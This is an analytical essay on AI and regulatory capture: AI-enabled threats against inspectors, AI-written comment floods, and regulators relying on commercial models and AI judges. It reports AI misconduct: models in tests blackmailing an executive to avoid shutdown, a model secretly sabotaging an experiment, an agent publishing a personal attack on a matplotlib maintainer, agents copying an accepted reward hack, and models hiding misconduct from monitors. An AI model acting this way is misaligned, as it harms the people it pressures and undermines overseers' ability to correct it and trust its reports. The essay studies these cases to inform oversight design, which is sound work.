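Persuasion works only if it changes what the inspector believes. A threat can work even if she is certain that the valve has failed, because it changes L, the gain from leniency. *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models policymakers who want to be reelected. Without outside pressure, this wish is enough to make them choose good policies, but they may choose differently if "nasty" interest groups can threaten them.

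The model suggests that the public should make such pressure harder to apply and public office more rewarding. It also implies that voters may be right to ignore damaging reports about a politician's private life, because the threat to publish an embarrassing story loses much of its force if nobody reacts to such stories.

In the later model by Dal Bó and colleagues, which adds bribes, cheaper threats lead to more corruption. AI could make personal threats cheaper by gathering the information about the target that they require. A human investigator might need a week to go through one inspector's old posts, court records and property records, whereas an AI system could do this for everyone in the agency. An inspector who has grown attached to the plant's AI system may also have told it something that could be used against her.

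#### Blackmail in tests and a real attack

In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported tests of 16 models from several developers in invented workplaces. In the best-known test, an AI system with access to company email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. The researchers cautioned that they had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm", according to Fortune (2025). The figure therefore shows that a model could choose blackmail without anyone telling it to, but not how often one would do so in ordinary work.

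The models are now old, so the test is a weaker guide to newer ones. Lynch and colleagues write that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, including in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Lynch and colleagues' own tests in the summer of 2026 found other kinds of misconduct. In a fictional AI laboratory, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and secretly sabotaged it in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 took a secret step in one run. The other ten models never did, although most of them sometimes interfered openly. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produced failures, so these rates don't describe everyday behavior either.

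One real case involved Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer whose job resembles an inspector's. He reviews changes to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. As he recounts in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), the project requires a human who understands any new code to be involved in submitting it. After he rejected a change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, the agent published a personal attack on him. Lynch and colleagues describe the attack as an attempt to make him reverse his decision.

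#### Who would face charges

If the plant's system threatened to reveal the inspector's affair unless she left the valve out of her report, the threat would probably be a crime, but perhaps not federal extortion. In *Sekhar v. United States* (2013), an investment manager threatened to expose a New York official's alleged affair unless the official recommended an investment. The Supreme Court overturned the manager's conviction under the main federal extortion law, which covers only obtaining property, because a recommendation is not property that someone can obtain. The same reasoning probably applies to an inspection report.

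Other laws cover the threat. Many states treat it as coercion, and section 1505 of title 18 covers threats meant to obstruct a proceeding pending before a federal agency. These laws would apply in the same way if a human manager had ordered the threat.

If nobody ordered the threat, the gap is wider than for bribery, where a prosecutor can at least charge the inspector who took the bribe. A threatened inspector is the victim, so the prosecutor is left with the people who set up or supervised the system, and would have to identify them and prove what they intended.

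The Rathbun case shows how difficult this could be. Nobody knew who ran the agent when it published the attack. Shambaugh reports in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the operator later contacted him anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. The attack may not have been a crime in any case, since harsh criticism is usually legal unless it is false and damaging.

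Legislators could close part of the gap by fining the company or the operator whenever their system threatens an official, regardless of intent. If the company could pay the fine, this would follow Dal Bó and Di Tella's advice to raise the cost of pressure.

An agency can also make threats less useful without finding out who made them. It could require inspectors to report every threat, and could then reassign the disputed finding to a colleague. A system with a file on every inspector could threaten the colleague too, so the agency might have to keep the colleague's name secret. The agency could also promise not to discipline staff over private matters unrelated to their work. That would protect a threatened inspector's job, but it would not help if her main fear was that her family would find out.

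Some pressure is legal. ProMarket mentions smear campaigns and costly lawsuits among the methods of influence that Di Tella studies. If the plant sued a US federal inspector for negligence at work, the government would normally replace her as the defendant, and this protection applies whoever sues. No comparable rule stops the plant's system from sending her superiors a polite, well-documented complaint every week. Banning complaints would also protect bad inspectors, but her superiors should at least know how many complaints come from one source.

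### Emails to an air regulator

A regulator in California has already faced a mass campaign that may have used AI. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025, its board voted on rules that would have set fees starting at $100 for new gas furnaces and $50 for new gas water heaters. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths.

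More than 20,000 emails opposed the plan, although items on the board's agenda usually attract a handful of comments at most. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises AI tools for writing individual advocacy letters (*AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology). Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but did not say who had paid for it. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. Insiders at the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision.

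The evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. Nobody outside the campaign knows how CiviClick used AI. The company's chief executive said it had contacted more than half a million people, so many of the emails may have come from residents who really opposed the fees. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, according to Klink, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. Any of this could have swayed the board, and the result would have been reversed if two members had voted differently.

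The agency's security staff asked a small sample of senders whether they had written. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their emails and three knew nothing about them. The agency said it had too few replies to draw a conclusion. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share of unauthorized emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. In March 2026, state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). "Astroturf" means fake grassroots support.

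#### The cost of reading everything

A company could also benefit from mass submissions that convince nobody, because they use up an agency's time. If staff spent two minutes on each of 20,000 emails, they would need about 670 hours, or four months of one person's work. They can answer identical form letters together, but AI can word every letter differently. A US federal agency that makes a rule must also respond to the significant points in the comments, and a court may strike down the rule if the agency overlooks one.

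The chemical plant could do the same to the inspector. Suppose it must report every unusual sensor reading, and its AI system sends 3,000 a year. All are accurate, and one concerns the valve. At five minutes each, she would need 250 hours to read them, so she may never reach the one that matters. A rule requiring disclosure does not protect her from excessive disclosure. The agency could require the plant to rank the readings by danger and have a named person certify the ranking.

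#### What the law covers

Laws against impersonation and fraud already apply to comments sent in someone's name without permission, whether a person or an AI system wrote them. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments the FCC received in a 2017 proceeding on internet regulation were fake, and then used such laws in response. Three companies that had supplied comments agreed to pay more than $4 million in total. The fake comments were submitted years before ChatGPT was released, so this kind of deception doesn't require AI.

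California's bot law would need clearer wording. It requires disclosure that an account is automated when someone uses it to influence people on political or commercial matters. But if software writes an email and sends it in a resident's name with her consent, it is unclear whether the email comes from an automated account.

The largest gap is in disclosing who pays for comment campaigns. The Lobbying Disclosure Act applies to federal lobbying, so it did not cover the South Coast campaign, and it exempts written comments in public proceedings anyway. A rule requiring comment campaigns to name their funders would work as well for an AI-run company as for any other, because it would depend on the payment, regardless of who or what wrote the comments.

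No rule stops residents from letting software write letters that express their own views, and a ban would silence people who find writing hard. An agency can still give less weight to the number of letters and more to what they contain. It could also ask senders to confirm their comments when they submit them. To check a past campaign, it could contact 400 senders at random. If all of them replied, it could estimate the share of unauthorized comments to within about five percentage points, but few of the senders South Coast contacted replied.

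## Overseers that rely on AI models

An inspector who receives 3,000 sensor readings a year will probably have an AI system read them for her. If it picks out the one about the valve, it saves her 250 hours. But the system then strongly affects m, her belief that a fault exists, and someone else built it, possibly the company she inspects. An agency could also let the system do the whole inspection. That would remove several human weaknesses, but the system might miss the same faults as the AI that runs the plant.

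### Regulators that already use commercial models

US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Of these, 102 ran on a version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 on Anthropic's Claude. The count excludes the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

Many of these uses create no conflict of interest. The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs uses Microsoft's Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other inspection data, as Graham (2026) reports in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*. These inspections cover hospitals, which Microsoft doesn't run. The office would have a conflict if it used Copilot to audit the department's purchases from Microsoft.

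The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) comes closer to a real conflict, because it has planned for its staff to use a product that it is investigating. Its *Privacy Impact Assessment Microsoft 365 (M365)* (2025) lists Copilot among the products covered and notes that staff may keep law-enforcement documents in the system. Three months later, Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported that the agency was investigating whether Microsoft illegally monopolizes parts of the business software market with products that include Copilot. These sources don't show that the lawyers on the case use Copilot, since the rollout was to begin with email.

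The FTC has also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The privacy assessment lists no product from either company. But Microsoft has built much of Copilot on OpenAI's models, so an FTC lawyer could rely on them even if the agency had bought nothing from OpenAI.

Similarly, Senate offices are allowed to use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced tools at the center of the debate over AI rules, according to *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026). Keeping overseers away from a company's products is also a problem, because they then know less about what they regulate.

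The Department of Transportation plans to have Google's Gemini draft safety rules. ProPublica reported that the presenter at a demonstration in December 2025 told staff Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The sample Gemini produced seemed to lack the actual text of the regulation. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also controls Waymo, whose driverless taxis the department regulates. So a model from Waymo's sister company could write the first draft of a rule on driverless cars.

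### Influence without a payment

A company that supplies an AI tool could affect an investigation through the tool's search results, summaries or drafts. Suppose a lawyer is investigating a software company that made the AI tool she uses. She has 40,000 of the company's emails and reads the 400 that the tool ranks highest. If the tool ranks the ten emails showing that the company knew about a dangerous defect just below the cutoff, she never opens them, even though the tool's output contains no false statement. A summary could also leave out the most damaging sentence in an interview, and a draft could describe the defect as an "issue" without her thinking to change the word.

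None of this has to be deliberate. A company might train its model to be careful about accusing anyone of wrongdoing, which would also make it careful about accusing the company. But none of the cases above shows that a supplier influenced a regulator in this way.

The safeguards in these cases mostly protect secrets. The FTC's contract bars the provider from accessing or reviewing the agency's data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took similar care with Elsa, the chatbot it launched in 2025 on Anthropic's Claude. A reviewer said the agency didn't want Anthropic's engineers to see its files, according to NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*. These limits stop a supplier from reading about an investigation, but its model could still rank the evidence badly.

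#### Dependence on a supplier

There is better evidence that agencies come to depend on a model. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told Congress that more than 90% of FDA reviewers use AI tools, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. In February 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The health department barred Claude but kept ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting*. An FDA employee told NOTUS that the agency had spent a year training reviewers to use the tool, and that the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts".

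An agency with that much to lose has a reason to avoid a quarrel with its supplier, which adds to L in the reporting model. Low prices can increase this dependence. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to supply federal agencies with their chatbots for a year for $1. Yet the government dropped Claude despite the disruption, so dependence did not protect Anthropic. Dependence might matter more when the decision is made by a mid-level official who would have to explain the disruption.

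#### Whether existing rules cover suppliers

Section 208 of title 18, the federal conflict-of-interest law, covers the financial interests of officials and people close to them. A lawyer who uses Copilot but owns no Microsoft shares has no such interest. Bribery law doesn't apply either, because an agency that buys useful software at the normal price has not received a bribe.

Procurement law comes closer to covering AI models. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for US government purchases, recognizes an organizational conflict of interest when a contractor's other activities could stop it from giving impartial advice or assistance. Its wording could cover a model that summarizes evidence about its maker. But the rule mainly targets contractors such as consultants, and purchasing officials usually look for conflicts before they award a contract. An agency that bought its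 office software in 2023 and began investigating the supplier in 2026 might never repeat the check.

In 2025 the White House budget office also told agencies to avoid getting locked in to one AI supplier, mainly to protect competition and value for money. An agency could follow that advice and still use a company's model to investigate that company.

### When the overseer is an AI system

If the agency replaces the inspector with software that reads the plant's records and decides what to report, the five channels of influence remain, but most of them now act on the people around the software.

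| Channel | What remains |
|---|---|
| Future employment | The software has no career, but its operator may hope to sell other products to the plant's owner |
| Personal familiarity | The software makes no friends, but it may share blind spots with the plant's AI system from the first day |
| Fees | The software has no salary, but its operator needs income |
| Budgets | Less money for computing means fewer or shallower checks |
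| Removal | The agency can replace or retrain the software without giving a reason |

Removal changes the most when overseers rely on AI models. A human inspector who faces dismissal can ask for reasons, answer them and appeal. The FDA's staff had no such procedure when Elsa, their AI assistant, was moved from Claude to Gemini. *Elsa's AI Model Migration* (Chew and Yang, 2026) describes the move as rapid, politically driven and largely unexplained. Elsa only assists human reviewers, but if it had decided the applications itself, the government would have replaced every reviewer at once over a dispute unrelated to medicines.

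Retraining a system is harder to notice than replacing it because the system keeps its name. An update could make it report a valve only when m is above 0.7 instead of 0.2. This would have the same result at every plant in the country as the hoped-for job in the inspector's case.

Software that doesn't care about being replaced has an advantage as an overseer, because it would not change its findings to avoid replacement. Models in the blackmail tests acted to prevent a shutdown, which is a reason to check whether each system cares about being replaced. Researchers have also found that AI systems trained against a monitor can learn to hide misconduct from it.

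### Judges that favor models like themselves

The closest equivalent to familiarity between two AI systems is similarity. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI judges give higher marks to models that make the same mistakes as the judges. Nine judges graded written answers to hard exam questions without seeing the correct answers. The models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which showed how far their mistakes overlapped.

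Accurate models agree often even when they have nothing in common, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected by chance. In its simplest form, the measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of questions, because both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If two models with that accuracy agree on 92.8%, they exceed the expected agreement by 10.8 points out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.6. The full measure also uses each model's confidence and doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement.

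All nine AI judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice test (51% to 41%). After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations between similarity and marks still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

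Shared mistakes can explain much of this without any favoritism. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given that answer itself. If the plant's system and the agency's system both wrongly treat a certain alloy as immune to corrosion, the agency's system will approve a false report about the valve even without any bias toward the plant's system.

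Goel and colleagues note that they showed a correlation, not a cause, and they relied on multiple-choice questions to measure similarity. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tried to separate favoritism from the quality of the answers. They had four families of open-weight models judge one another's answers in 9,312 trials, then compared how each family's answers did with a judge from that family and with the other three judges. Every family did better with its own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

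Part of the cause may be that judges favor text that is predictable to them. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for how predictable each answer was to the judge, the judges' measured preference for their own model family fell by 61%. This would also explain why hiding model names hardly helps. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, each judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding which model wrote it removed only about 8% of the bias.

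Other studies found little or no self-preference. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong evidence that leading models graded their own families more leniently. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used human scores to control for differences in difficulty and quality, and found no detectable family preference among three groups of models. Self-preference therefore seems to depend on the task and the judge, so an agency would have to test for it in its own work.

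These experiments also tested only how models judge answers, and a judge that prefers text from its own model family will not necessarily protect the company that made it. The direct, narrower danger is that a company could get a slightly easier review by writing its safety reports with the same model that the agency uses to read them, whether or not it chose the model for that reason.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

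In an AI-run organization, hundreds of AI agents may read each other's work and an overseer's decisions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test. An agent could pass the test only by using a trick that the instructions forbade, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it.

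In the main series, 7% of agents working alone cheated. When agents saw in a shared record that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated. When the record held only honest work, 4% did. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code. It was a good overseer by the usual standard, since it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents who saw the cheat in the record later cheated too, although the record labeled it rejected in nearly every case. One explanation is that the record showed them a method that worked.

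Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating more. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents still cheated after one warning. An overseer that mistakenly accepts an early cheat can therefore lead to more cheating, because other agents treat the acceptance as permission.

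All the tasks in Vaid's study were programming problems, and the experimenters planted the first cheat in most of them. The study tested whether cheating spreads among workers, but not whether it spreads to the overseer. An AI overseer that reads a company's records every day might come to treat a common violation as normal. This is conjecture, but an agency could test it by giving the overseer a few records with known violations every month.

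### When two reviewers make the same mistakes

As with human inspectors, a second AI reviewer helps only if the two fail on different cases. Suppose each of two AI reviewers misses 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss the same fault 1% of the time. If their errors are correlated, the chance is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where p is the share of faults that each one misses and r is the correlation between their errors. With p at 0.1 and r at 0.6, this is 0.01 + 0.054, or 6.4%. The second reviewer was supposed to reduce missed faults from 10% to 1%, but reduces them only to 6.4%.

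The correlation of 0.6 is high, but it has been observed in practice. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Across the 36 pairs of models, the correlation between errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.39. All nine models were wrong together on 51 questions, while fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

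Kohli converted this into a number of independent votes with the formula n / (1 + (n − 1) × r), which gives about 2.2 for nine judges (n) with an average correlation (r) of 0.39. Larger panels help little. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 judges were worth about two independent votes, while the ten in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth about 3.5. If an agency announced that all ten of its AI reviewers had cleared the plant, the public should count that as three or four independent opinions.

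### Rules on which models overseers may use

Four kinds of rule could reduce these problems. None requires proof that anyone intended to influence the overseer, so they would apply to an AI-run company as easily as to any other.

#### Different suppliers

An agency could forbid its staff to use a company's model when they investigate that company. It could also choose an AI overseer for a plant from a different supplier than the plant's own AI. These measures remove the supplier's commercial interest from the case. They require a second contract, another security review and more training, and the FDA's experience suggests that training is the most expensive of these. Office software is especially hard to separate, because the FTC can't easily give one team a different email system.

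The main objection is that leading models may resemble one another whoever makes them. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Those models are now old, but later studies also find considerable overlap. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, using different families would reduce the share of faults that both miss from 5.8% to 4.1%, which is a real improvement but still four times the figure for independent reviewers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that shared errors persisted across families, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found them even between chatbots and models built specifically to make decisions.

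The objection weakens the rule but does not defeat it. At the lowest correlation Kohli measured, 0.16, the rate of shared misses would be only 2.4%. An agency could test several models on old cases with known faults and choose the pair whose errors overlap least, regardless of brand. The second model does not have to be the best on its own. In the study of 32 judges, panels improved when the researchers swapped some of the six most accurate models for weaker ones that made different mistakes.

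#### Disclosure of the model

US agencies already have to report how they use AI. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists Copilot as the agency's tool for drafting documents and sorting email, with 1 to 100 users. The agency could extend this disclosure to individual cases with little effort by adding a line to each report.

The present rule leaves out most of what a company under investigation, or its critics, would want to know. The *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) allows an agency to report a common use once for all its offices, so readers can't tell whether a particular investigator used the tool. A product name such as Copilot also doesn't identify the model inside it. Disclosure has a drawback, though, because a company that knows which model will read its report can use that model to write it. An agency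 might therefore wait until the inspection is over to name the model.

#### Separate control of updates

If the supplier can change the model at any time, the agency doesn't know which version is doing the overseeing. The agency could insist on a fixed version and decide itself when to move to a new one. Before each change, it could run both versions on 200 past inspections with known faults. If the old version finds the faults in 180 of them and the new one in 150, the agency should ask why before accepting the update.

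This takes staff time, and an agency that delays updates may be left with a weaker model or an unrepaired security hole. It also protects only against interference by the supplier. In the FDA's case, the president ordered the change of models, and a contract with the supplier does not bind the president. A rule could still require the government to publish test results from before and after a change, much as it must give Congress reasons for removing an inspector general.

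#### Human re-checks of a random sample

People can reinspect some of the plants, as college staff did for the pollution audits in Gujarat. Of the four rules, this one depends least on how AI models differ. Human errors are also correlated, but apparently less than those of AI models. Kohli's corresponding estimates for human annotators were between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

Suppose two AI reviewers check 10,000 plants a year, and 500 of the plants have a serious fault. If both reviewers miss the same 6.4% of the faults, they clear 32 dangerous plants. Human inspectors then visit a random 500 of the roughly 9,500 cleared plants. If the inspectors recognize every fault, they have about an 82% chance of finding at least one of the 32. At three hours each, the visits take 1,500 hours, or most of one person's working year, not counting travel.

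The sample will miss most of the 32. Its main use is to show the agency how often its reviewers fail together, which the agency can't learn from their agreement. The estimate from one year would be rough because the inspectors would expect to find only one or two faults. The agency would therefore have to combine several years or visit more of the riskiest plants. The inspectors also have to test the valves themselves instead of rereading the records that the AI reviewers used.
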